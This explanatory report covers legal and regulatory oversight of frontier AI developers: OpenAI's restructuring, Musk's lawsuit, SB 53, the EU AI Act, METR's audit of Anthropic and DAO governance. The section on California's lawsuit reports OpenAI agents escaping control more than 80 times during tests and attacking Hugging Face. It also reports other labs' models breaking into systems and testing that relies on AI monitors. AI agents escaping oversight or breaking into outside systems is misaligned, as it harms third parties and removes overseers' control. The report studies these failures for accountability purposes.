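An attorney general can hire experts for a few months to review a single transaction, but checking a company's conduct every year takes permanent staff. Under California's memorandum, the OpenAI Foundation reimburses the state for expert reviews of a short list of major changes, such as a sale of control. The clause doesn't cover everyday oversight, so the state will probably have to pay if Attorney General Bonta wants an engineer to examine how OpenAI monitors its agents.

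California Attorney General Bonta agreed not to object to the restructuring while "expressly and solely relying" on what OpenAI had told his office. This wording protects the state, because the promise not to object holds only if OpenAI left out no material facts. In May 2026 the coalition EyesOnOpenAI (2026) asked Bonta to revisit the deal, citing new evidence from Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. To reopen it, he would presumably have to show that OpenAI had withheld material facts. Even then, a court might be reluctant to unwind the restructuring because investors have put tens of billions of dollars into the new company.

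Politics also matters because both attorneys general are elected. The memorandum's opening clauses credit OpenAI with thousands of jobs and over a billion dollars a year in economic benefit to California, and mention expected tax revenue. These benefits have little to do with whether a charity is serving humanity. Bonta also listed OpenAI's promise to stay in California among the concessions he had won, though that promise seems to do little for most of humanity.

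A company that can move its headquarters has some leverage over an official who wants to keep jobs in the state, even if it never threatens to leave. Moving would have limited legal effect, because California would keep its authority over the Foundation as long as the Foundation did business or held assets there, and Delaware's authority doesn't depend on where the offices are. OpenAI has promised to stay, but the promise is weak because it is subject to the directors' duties and the Foundation's ability to advance its mission. The Foundation must give Bonta 21 days' notice before approving a move.

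Companies also lobby attorneys general about each other. In spring 2026, OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, wrote to Bonta and Jennings accusing Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, of colluding against OpenAI, according to a Sacramento Bee article published on ArcaMax.

Outsiders can rarely force an attorney general to act. Musk named California's attorney general, Bonta, in his lawsuit against OpenAI. MLex's *California AG Bonta asks to be dismissed from Musk-OpenAI US lawsuit* (2025) reports that Bonta asked the judge to dismiss him from the case. He relied partly on the Eleventh Amendment, which protects states from most lawsuits in federal court.

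### Musk v. Altman

Musk had a better chance than an ordinary citizen of having a court hear his case, because he co-founded OpenAI and gave it about $38 million. In August 2024 he sued Altman, Brockman and OpenAI in federal court in California. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) describes the three-week trial that followed in Oakland in spring 2026.

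Two claims went to the jury. Musk alleged breach of charitable trust, meaning the defendants had taken money given for a charitable purpose and used it for something else. He also alleged unjust enrichment, meaning they had kept gains they had no right to. He accused Microsoft of helping with the breach by investing $10 billion in 2023.

Musk wanted hundreds of billions of dollars in damages, Altman's removal from OpenAI's board and an end to the company's for-profit status, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. His damages expert traced $134 billion of OpenAI's value, about 3,500 times what Musk gave, to his donations.

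Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, argued that "you can't steal a charity". He accepted that a nonprofit may own a business, as a museum may own a gift shop, but said that at OpenAI the shop had taken over the museum and was selling the Picassos. Molo also questioned Brockman about a journal entry from OpenAI's early days that described creating a for-profit company without Musk as "morally bankrupt".

Altman and Brockman testified that Musk had demanded control of OpenAI, stopped funding it when they refused, and tried to merge it into his car company, Tesla. In their account, he sued only after OpenAI had succeeded and he had started a competitor, xAI. OpenAI's lawyers argued that his donations came with no conditions and that the company had to restructure to compete with Google DeepMind.

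#### Why the case turned on dates

A plaintiff has three years to sue for breach of charitable trust, and Musk filed on 5 August 2024. His claim was therefore too late if it arose before 5 August 2021.

| | Musk's account | OpenAI's account |
|---|---|---|
| Key event | Microsoft's $10 billion investment | The end of Musk's direct donations, and the creation of the for-profit |
| Year | 2023 | 2017 and 2019 |
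| Was the suit in time? | Yes | No |

Musk said that the breach wasn't complete until 2023, or at least that he didn't know about it before then. He also said that Microsoft's investment had led OpenAI to remove its profit caps. OpenAI formally abolished the caps in October 2025. Before trial, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers twice refused to end the case over timing, because the answer depended on disputed facts.

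On 18 May 2026 the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late. They found for Microsoft on the same ground. The verdict was only advisory, so Gonzalez Rogers could have rejected it, but she accepted it and said a substantial amount of evidence supported it. At the time she was hearing Musk's damages expert, the first witness in a separate phase on remedies. The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026) reports that the jurors answered only the questions about timing on the verdict form.

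The court therefore never decided whether anyone had betrayed the charity's purpose, though both sides spoke as if the answer were clear. OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, told reporters that the jury had found that Musk's claims were stories, and that the facts showed that OpenAI was a "mission-driven organization". Musk wrote that Altman and Brockman had undoubtedly enriched themselves by stealing a charity, and that "the only question is WHEN they did it!"

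Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. If he wins the appeal, the most likely result is another trial, because no jury or judge has yet weighed the evidence on the charitable trust claim.

A short time limit on lawsuits works badly when an organisation changes gradually. A donor who sued over OpenAI's new subsidiary in 2019 would probably have been told that the profit caps and the nonprofit's control still protected the mission. By the time OpenAI gave up the caps, the same donor could easily have been too late to sue over the subsidiary. There are still good reasons for time limits. OpenAI's employees and investors had relied on its structure for years before Musk sued, and he had a commercial interest in damaging a rival. California's attorney general generally has ten years to bring charitable trust claims, so a private plaintiff's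 three-year limit matters less if the attorney general is willing to sue.

The trial did accomplish something that the attorneys general's review had not, by making OpenAI's leaders answer questions in public and under oath.

### California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026, about two months after announcing an investigation. He alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without the safeguards needed to protect the public. According to the complaint, OpenAI deliberately left out or removed protections while testing its models, broke its own internal policies, and missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped.

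The complaint also alleges that OpenAI misled people by assuring them that it ran its tests in secure environments and monitored them closely. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, which is more than it had disclosed publicly, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). NPR adds that the state accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety.

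California says its subpoenas to OpenAI produced much less information than it asked for. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the state's complaint that OpenAI supplied "just a smattering of publicly available information", along with blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. These are allegations, and OpenAI may have had legitimate reasons to redact details that would help hackers. But if they are true, OpenAI disclosed very little even when legally required to answer.

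#### The legal claims and what the state wants

The suit relies on California's unfair competition law and on public nuisance law. The unfair competition law covers almost any unlawful, unfair or deceptive business practice, whether or not it involves competitors. A public nuisance is an activity that endangers a whole community, such as poisoning a river, and a court can order whoever is responsible to remove the danger.

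In the complaint, the state asks for an injunction, an order to abate the nuisance, and civil penalties. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) and NPR both report that the state wants monetary damages, but the complaint's caption refers to civil penalties, which punish a company rather than compensate its victims.

Under the unfair competition law, the penalty is up to $2,500 per violation, so the total depends on how the court counts violations. If it counted only 80 losses of control, OpenAI would owe at most $200,000, which is trivial for a company of its size. If it found that OpenAI had misled ten million customers and counted each one as a violation, the maximum would be $25 billion. Any penalty that the Foundation itself had to pay would come out of charitable assets, which Bonta is also responsible for protecting.

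An order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably do more for public safety than a fine. OpenAI may argue that it has already removed the danger by monitoring its agents more closely. The state would presumably reply that it can't judge that claim until OpenAI describes every incident.

The caption cites neither charity law nor the October 2025 memorandum, and the opening allegations don't mention the memorandum either. Its absence is a little surprising, because OpenAI promised in it to give Bonta's office "timely information about its operations". If OpenAI has stonewalled the investigation, it may have broken that promise too. But the memorandum sets no fine for a breach, and a charity claim would have meant proving that directors had neglected a vaguely worded mission, which is much harder than proving that a company said it was monitoring its tests when it wasn't.

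California could have brought the same claims against a company with no public mission. OpenAI's structure has so far given the state no visible advantage in court cases over this kind of failure.

#### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He added that the company took misalignment seriously and had dealt constructively with Bonta's office. His complaint has some force, since Anthropic and Meta have disclosed break-ins by their own models. According to Johnson, nonprofit evaluators such as METR have told Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models during tests, or on written instructions to restrain them. However, the state's main allegation is that OpenAI knew its testing was unsafe and told the public otherwise, and OpenAI cannot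 defend itself against that by showing that other labs have the same problem.

### Other lawsuits and investigations

Only California and Delaware have a clear claim to supervise OpenAI's charity, but any state can enforce its own consumer laws. Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI and Altman in June 2026. The ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO* lists claims of deceptive practices, negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, based partly on ChatGPT's alleged role in a death and a mass shooting. After the Hugging Face attack, a coalition of states wrote to OpenAI demanding answers, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. In October the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces federal consumer law, demanded documents about safety incidents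 from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *OpenAI Report Card*.

People who say a product injured them can sue on their own behalf. In Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), a 34-year-old Californian says OpenAI nearly caused his death. He wants damages and an order requiring safeguards for other users.

Campaign groups have a harder time in court than attorneys general. Four days before Bonta sued, four nonprofits asked the same court for an injunction against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies heavily on the companies' own warnings, including Dario Amodei's estimate of about a 25% chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly". But since 2004, private plaintiffs have been able to sue under California's unfair competition law only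 if they have lost money or property because of the conduct they complain about, and a prediction of future harm doesn't meet that requirement, however credible it is.

### Who can enforce which duty

The table leaves aside laws written specifically for AI.

| Duty | Who can go to court | Record so far |
|---|---|---|
| Serve the charitable purpose (OpenAI Foundation) | Attorneys general of California and Delaware; the Foundation's directors; sometimes a donor | The states' review ended in an agreement; Musk sued too late |
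| Balance profit, affected people and public benefit (OpenAI and Anthropic) | Shareholders with a large enough holding | No Delaware court appears to have enforced this duty against a board |
| Keep promises made to an attorney general (OpenAI) | The attorney general who obtained them | No known lawsuit |
| Tell consumers the truth (all companies) | State attorneys general; the FTC; customers who lost money | California and Florida have sued; the FTC is investigating |
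| Avoid harming third parties (all companies) | The people harmed; the state, over a public nuisance | California has sued |

These duties do little about a company that takes a reckless risk that happens to cause no harm. Suppose a developer skips half of its planned safety tests, makes no false statement about them and releases a model that hurts nobody. If the developer is Google or Meta, no outsider has an obvious claim. At Anthropic, shareholders with enough stock could sue, but they would have to show that no sensible director would have approved the release. At OpenAI, an attorney general could ask whether the Foundation had neglected its mission, but the directors could reply that getting ahead of a less careful rival served that mission.

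Ordinary citizens also can't sue the bodies at the top over bad oversight. If the Foundation never staffs its safety committee, only the attorneys general and the Foundation's own directors could take it to court. Anthropic's trust probably isn't subject to charity enforcement at all, so the public would have no legal remedy if its trustees approved of everything management did.

A company can also openly withdraw a promise. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment not to train more capable models without adequate safeguards, and nobody outside the company had an obvious way to enforce it. If Anthropic had left the promise on its website and secretly ignored it, a state could have sued for deception. Consumer law therefore gives developers a reason to keep their safety promises, but also to make fewer and vaguer ones.

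## Safety laws, audits and disclosure

California's main AI safety law, SB 53, deals with part of this problem by requiring large developers to publish safety promises and keep them. It has been in force since January 2026 and applies whatever a company's legal form, so Google and Meta have the same duties as OpenAI and Anthropic.

### What California requires

SB 53 applies in full to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish and follow a framework describing how it manages catastrophic risk. This is the risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion of damage. Each developer must also publish a safety report with every new frontier model and report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency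 Services within 15 days.

The law protects employees who work on these risks if they report a serious danger to the authorities, and large developers must give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns internally. Employees who suffer retaliation can sue. Only the attorney general can sue over other violations, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, compared with OpenAI's 2026 compute budget of $50 billion.

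The definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. Most of it covers events that cause death, injury or a catastrophe. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a hacking test and injured nobody, so OpenAI could argue that it had no duty to report the attack. Incident reports are confidential, though California will publish an anonymised yearly summary from 2027. The state doesn't appear to have fined anyone under SB 53 so far.

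### What the European Union requires

The EU AI Act has stronger penalties. It presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk". The developer of such a model must test it, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents to the European Commission. These duties took effect in August 2025, and a year later the Commission gained the power to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $40 billion, the maximum is $1.2 billion.

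The Commission can also demand documents, have its own experts examine a model, and order a developer to withdraw it from the European market. No Californian official has comparable powers under SB 53. However, the Act largely exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, which is when OpenAI lost control of its agents. The Commission doesn't appear to have fined a frontier developer under these rules yet.

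Most leading developers show that they comply by following a code of practice, which is voluntary and which Meta declined to sign in 2025.

### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI already had its Preparedness Framework when these laws took effect. In May 2026 it published a second policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its legal duties in California and Europe.

| | Preparedness Framework (2025) | Frontier Governance Framework (2026) |
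|---|---|---|
| Harm it covers | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | More than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in damage, from one incident |
| Models used only inside OpenAI | Covered | Covered "in some cases", for the risk that a model evades oversight |
| Outside testing | OpenAI works with outside evaluators | OpenAI "may" ask for outside input |
| A model reaches the highest risk level during development | OpenAI stops further development until it has specified safeguards | No explicit promise to stop development |
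| Changes | The chief executive or a delegate decides, subject to the board | The legal department oversees them; material ones go to the Safety and Security Committee, and OpenAI publishes them within 30 days |

Not For Private Gain calls the newer document a watered-down version of the older one. This is mostly right about OpenAI's promises, but the newer document covers much smaller disasters and adds a category for harmful manipulation, though OpenAI describes its approach to manipulation as exploratory.

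SB 53 gives OpenAI a reason to promise less in its legal framework. Suppose the company has outsiders test nine of its next ten models, but skips the tenth because the launch is urgent. If the framework promised outside testing every time, the attorney general could sue over the tenth model. Under the actual wording, OpenAI only "may" use outside testing, so it would have kept its word. SB 53 mostly requires developers to describe their approach to each subject, so describing a weak approach can be enough to comply.

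SB 53 requires developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, including the risk that a model evades oversight. OpenAI may have interpreted this requirement too narrowly, because for internal use its framework seems to address only the risk of models evading oversight.

OpenAI (2026) defends the arrangement by saying that the Preparedness Framework is still the foundation of its approach and goes beyond what the law requires. There are decent reasons to keep the documents separate, since the laws use their own definitions and a company needs to be able to revise its internal methods quickly. The older framework also has some legal significance because SB 53 prohibits materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but OpenAI can still weaken it if it does so openly. Legislators could largely remove the incentive to promise less by setting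 minimum requirements, such as outside tests of every frontier model.

### What investors are entitled to know

Stock market law gives outsiders another source of information. Since its listing in November 2026, Anthropic has had to publish quarterly and annual reports and announce certain important events within four business days. People who bought shares in the offering have the right and a financial reason to sue if the prospectus was materially false, and they usually do not have to prove that anyone meant to deceive them.

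Information is "material" if a reasonable investor would think it important. If one of Anthropic's agents broke into a small charity's computers, safety researchers would want to know, but the break-in might not be material to a company worth $1.5 trillion. OpenAI has not yet listed, so it doesn't have to file the regular reports required of listed companies.

Anthropic's filings show that investor disclosure can sometimes reveal what safety experts want to know. The company's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". The threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI was contributing much to the research, and if AI is plausibly the cause. As Cotra (2026) reports in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic told investors in early November 2026 that it "may imminently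 meet" this threshold. An outside evaluator then published its own assessment. On 10 November Anthropic amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed.

### METR's inspection of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is one of the closest looks any outsider has had at a frontier developer. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on computing power, staffing, employees' use of AI, and unreleased models' test scores. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

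METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, where scores had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate.

This figure is quite uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, other reasonable analyses of the scores give 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowers it to 1.4. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true acceleration were 1.3 or 3. It was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, adds that the team was not unanimous about the main conclusion.

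Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the project, estimated what a doubling would require. Progress comes from both better algorithms and more computing power, and the growth in computing power had not sped up, so algorithms must have improved more than twice as fast, perhaps up to three times. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers and chips for experiments. If the two matter equally, researchers' output has to rise by the square of the speed-up in algorithms, or roughly four to nine times. She raises this to about ten because each new improvement is harder to find than the last.

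In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated their own speed-up at about 12 times. The two numbers are consistent, but this is weak confirmation because METR regarded the polls as very loose evidence and Cotra's calculation starts from METR's own estimate.

#### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress, forecasts, and details of what might slow the research down. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR was allowed to say where the redactions affected its conclusions, and it warned that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

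Anthropic's reason for withholding the evidence is plausible and fits both its mission and its business. Publishing a recipe for faster AI research would help less careful developers. But this only justifies keeping the evidence from competitors. Anthropic could still show it to a regulator that had a duty of confidentiality and could keep it safe from hackers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, praises Anthropic for allowing the investigation and endorses a suggestion that Congress subpoena the company.

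#### The company's own risk report

METR also checked what Anthropic had told the public in August. The published version of Anthropic's risk report said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version put the central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

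The difference matters because the threshold in Anthropic's policy is two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. The public statement was defensible as a best guess, but it left out the doubt that would have interested a regulator.

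METR (2026) had found more basic faults in Anthropic's February risk report. It accepted the report's conclusion that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence that appeared later. The report itself relied on a small staff survey, in which Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR expected Anthropic to revise the report in response.

### What voluntary access can prove

An inspector invited by a company can show that the company's public account is incomplete, as METR did. METR's criticism is more believable because it had reasons to be polite. It acknowledges that objecting to redactions could affect its future access to companies, and one team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

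An invited inspector is much less able to show that nothing is wrong. Anthropic could refuse individual requests from METR, and halfway through the inspection it dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR had not yet reached any conclusion about that split, so the decision may have had an innocent explanation, but outsiders still can't verify how much computing power the company uses for safety. METR also worked from records and interviews, and didn't ask to try the unreleased models.

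The terms have at least improved. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published only two weeks earlier, that Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication. Anthropic made no redactions, but the reviewers had seen only the company's own report. Google, Meta and OpenAI have also given METR access to their most capable internal models, in a pilot exercise with Anthropic described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

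All of this depends on the companies continuing to agree. METR can ask questions and publish a judgement, but it can't impose consequences, and a developer with something to hide can choose not to invite it.

### The White House Accord

The US government has asked companies to make outside audits routine. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general). The accord provides for internal controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and oversight by company boards. According to Reuters, the White House said on 3 December that the six companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

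The companies must choose their auditors a month before anyone has settled the minimum standards. A developer could hire a firm with little experience of AI and still meet the deadline.

The Accord is voluntary (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #83*, 2026), and there is no known penalty for breaking it. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reports that the commitments are "morally binding" and that federal legislation could follow. Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) sums up one of the terms as "police yourselves". A company that openly withdrew would probably face only embarrassment and the president's annoyance. That annoyance may be a deterrent, given what the government did to Anthropic over the Pentagon contract, but it depends on what the president cares about.

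### Companies that help write the rules

AI companies argue that good rules need their expertise, and METR's work partly supports this. Its staff needed Anthropic's researchers to explain what the internal numbers meant. The idea of a published safety framework also came from outside government. METR proposed it, companies tried it, and California then made it law. Officials who wrote rules without talking to developers would probably choose thresholds that soon became outdated.

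But the people with this expertise also have a lot of money at stake. In June 2026, OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* proposed a national framework based on state safety laws and a stronger role for the federal government's AI testing centre. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that the blueprint came out a day after a White House executive order on AI and in the same week that Altman met congressional leaders. OpenAI at least published its proposal, so opponents could criticise it before Congress acted.

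Anthropic was confidentially circulating a draft AI safety bill in Congress when Politico published it on 16 October 2026. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Under the draft, outside evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by convincing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said this wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

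A requirement to go to court is understandable from a company that the Pentagon had just blacklisted, and it would protect every developer from a vindictive official. Requiring proof that a disaster is "imminent" is harder to defend. METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic with the company's cooperation and still couldn't say whether research had sped up by a factor of 1.3 or 3. A government with less access would struggle to prove that a disaster was close in time to prevent it.

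The industry also spends money on elections. Leading the Future, a political committee launched in August 2025, announced more than $100 million in commitments from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman, who gave his own money. It favours light national rules over state laws, and one of its first targets was Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's AI safety bill. Meta has funded its own committees. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who want stronger AI safeguards.

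Anthropic's donation fits its stated mission better than a campaign against regulation would. It also serves the company's commercial interests, because stricter rules would make rivals pay for precautions that Anthropic says it already takes. Voters can't easily tell which motive matters more, so disclosure rules should apply equally to all developers, whichever side they support. A rule could require companies to publish any bill they draft when they first send it to a legislator, so that Congress could use their expertise and everyone else could check the draft.

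## Decentralised autonomous organisations

To enforce safety laws, officials need a developer they can inspect and fine. A decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO) may have no directors, staff or registered office, only token holders who vote and software on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together. Some people want to build AI this way so that no company or government can control it alone. There is little experience of this so far, but DAOs that run financial services have been voting for years on decisions involving real money, and much of their voting is public.

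### From proposal to execution

Suppose a DAO runs a lending service and has $50 million in its treasury. A member wants to spend $2 million of it on a security review. In a typical DAO, the process works roughly like this:

1. She writes the payment as a piece of code and submits it. She usually needs a minimum number of tokens to do this, which keeps out spam.
2. The DAO waits a day or more before voting starts, so that people can read the proposal and organise against it.
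3. Members vote for several days, with one vote per token. They can delegate their votes to someone who follows the DAO's business more closely.
4. The proposal passes if it gets more votes for than against and reaches the quorum, the minimum number of votes for a valid result.
5. The approved code waits in a queue, often for a couple of days, while anyone can check what it will do.
6. Someone triggers the code, and the software pays the money. No treasurer can refuse.

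Members can use the same process to replace the lending software or the voting rules themselves.

Many DAOs depart from this model. Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations*, examined 48 large DAOs on the Ethereum blockchain. In 13 of them, only people on an approved list can make proposals. Half of the 48 hold their votes on a website called Snapshot instead of on the blockchain. Voting on Snapshot is free and draws more people than voting on Ethereum, where every vote costs a fee. But a Snapshot result has no effect unless someone with access to the treasury carries it out. This is often a group that shares a multisig, a wallet that releases money only when enough of its keyholders sign.

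The waiting period in step 5 also depends on people. Madhwal, Lebedev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Systematizing DAO Governance* that a delay helps only if someone can cancel a proposal that turns out to be dangerous. Many DAOs therefore let a small council pause the system or veto a decision. Outsiders can't always find out who has such powers. *Demystifying the DAO Governance Process* (2024) identified 665 DAOs whose voting software has special functions that unknown parties could control.

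### How a small minority can win

If a DAO has 1,000,000 tokens and turnout is 8%, members cast 80,000 votes, so a member with 40,001 tokens, just over 4% of the total, can decide the result alone. Real turnout is often lower. In the median DAO that Madhwal and colleagues studied, it was about 4.3% of all tokens, so a member with a little over 2% could decide a vote. For comparison, *Analyzing Voting Power in Decentralized Governance* (Fritsch, Müller and Wattenhofer, 2022) cites a turnout of about 70% of shares at the meetings of American companies.

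A quorum makes this harder. Many DAOs count only votes in favour towards it, so with a quorum of 50,000 our member would need another 9,999 votes. She could persuade other people or buy more tokens. At $10 each, 50,000 tokens would cost $500,000, or somewhat more because her buying would push up the price. If the treasury holds $5 million, buying enough votes to empty it is very profitable, as long as the other members don't notice in time. *SoK* (2024), a survey of attacks on DAOs, also finds takeovers most attractive where the treasury is valuable compared with the voting tokens.

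Quadratic voting is a popular idea for reducing the power of large token holders. The cost of votes is the square of their number, so 1 vote costs 1 token, 10 votes cost 100 and 100 votes cost 10,000. Someone with 10,000 tokens gets 100 votes, while a hundred people with 100 tokens each get 1,000 votes between them.

Unfortunately, quadratic voting rewards people who split their tokens among several wallets. If the large holder divides her 10,000 tokens equally among 100 wallets, each wallet gets 10 votes and she gets 1,000 in total. With 10,000 wallets, she gets 10,000 votes. Opening a wallet costs almost nothing and requires no identification, so on an anonymous blockchain quadratic voting mainly penalises honest people. Checking identities would fix this, but members would then have to trust whoever checks them, and many joined to avoid that kind of dependence.

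### How concentrated the votes are

Researchers mostly use two measures. The Gini coefficient runs from 0, when every holder has the same amount, to almost 1, when one holder out of many has everything. For n holders with holdings x₁ to xₙ and an average holding of x̄, it is

G = Σ|xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²x̄),

where the sum covers every ordered pair of holders. If three people have 1 token each and a fourth has 97, the differences add up to 576 and G = 576/800 = 0.72. The maximum for four people is 0.75.

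The Nakamoto coefficient is the smallest number of holders who together have more than half of the votes. In this example it is 1, because the fourth person wins every vote. It is a better guide to control than the Gini score, because a DAO with two equal members has a Gini score of 0, meaning perfect equality, even though only two people run it, and a million holders with a few cents each can push the score close to 1 without changing who wins.

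Fritsch and colleagues calculated both measures for the lending service Compound, the exchange Uniswap and ENS, which provides readable names for blockchain addresses. Ten months later, Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues did the same for 21 DAOs in *The Hidden Shortcomings of (D)AOs* (2023), leaving out tokens held by exchanges and software contracts.

| | Token holders, March 2022 | Gini among delegates, March 2022 | Nakamoto coefficient, March 2022 | Nakamoto coefficient, January 2023 |
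|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compound | 188,198 | 0.987 | 8 | 6 |
| Uniswap | 306,580 | 0.995 | 11 | 11 |
| ENS | 57,511 | 0.908 | 18 | 19 |

For comparison, the Gini coefficient of wealth in the United States is about 0.85. Voting power in the three DAOs in the table is less concentrated than in most. In 17 of the 21 DAOs that Feichtinger and colleagues studied, fewer than ten delegates held a majority, and in about half of them three or fewer did. In a 2023 study of nine financial DAOs, Tom Barbereau and colleagues also found that voting rights were concentrated and that few people exercised them. They called this timocracy, or rule by property owners.

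Newer studies find voting power no less concentrated. *Fairness in Token Delegation* (2025) puts the Gini coefficient of voting power above 0.94 at all five of the DAOs it covers. In October 2026 Madhwal and colleagues found a median Nakamoto coefficient of 2 across 52 DAOs, and the largest delegate typically held 42% of the delegated votes. In 24 of the 38 DAOs where they could calculate how many delegates were needed to reach the quorum, one was enough. Another 11 DAOs had a quorum higher than the total delegated vote, so they couldn't pass anything until more people delegated. The sample leaves out DAOs that vote only on Snapshot and includes many that are barely active.

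These figures count wallets rather than people. One person can own several wallets, so real control is probably more concentrated than it looks.

Delegation could in principle spread power by letting thousands of small holders pool their votes, but it hardly did so at Compound and Uniswap. In 2022, delegates who represented a range of holders had less than 10% of the votes at these DAOs. The rest belonged to delegates who got most of their votes from a single wallet, often probably their own. At ENS, delegates who represented a range of holders had about 60% of the votes. ENS had given tokens to its users and required them to choose a delegate when they claimed them, which seems an easy reform for other DAOs to copy.

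Large holders don't often override everyone else. Fritsch and colleagues found that the largest Compound delegates disagreed with the small ones on only 6 of 84 proposals. This is mildly reassuring, although people may not bother to propose things the largest delegates are known to dislike. There is also some evidence that insiders decide matters among themselves. Kitzler, Balietti and colleagues found in *The Governance of Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (2023) that in about a fifth of the DAOs they studied, the DAO's own contributors had settled at least one vote without needing anyone else. Tokens also changed hands shortly before about 15% of the 8,116 votes they checked.

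### The DAO and the reversal of Ethereum's ledger

In spring 2016, investors put about 12 million ether, Ethereum's currency, worth around $150 million, into a venture fund called The DAO. Token holders were supposed to vote on which projects to back. On 17 June, before the fund had backed any projects, someone found a flaw that let them withdraw the same money repeatedly before the software updated their balance. They moved about 3.6 million ether into a separate account, where the fund's rules stopped them from spending it for several weeks. Friendly hackers then used the same flaw to move much of the rest to safety.

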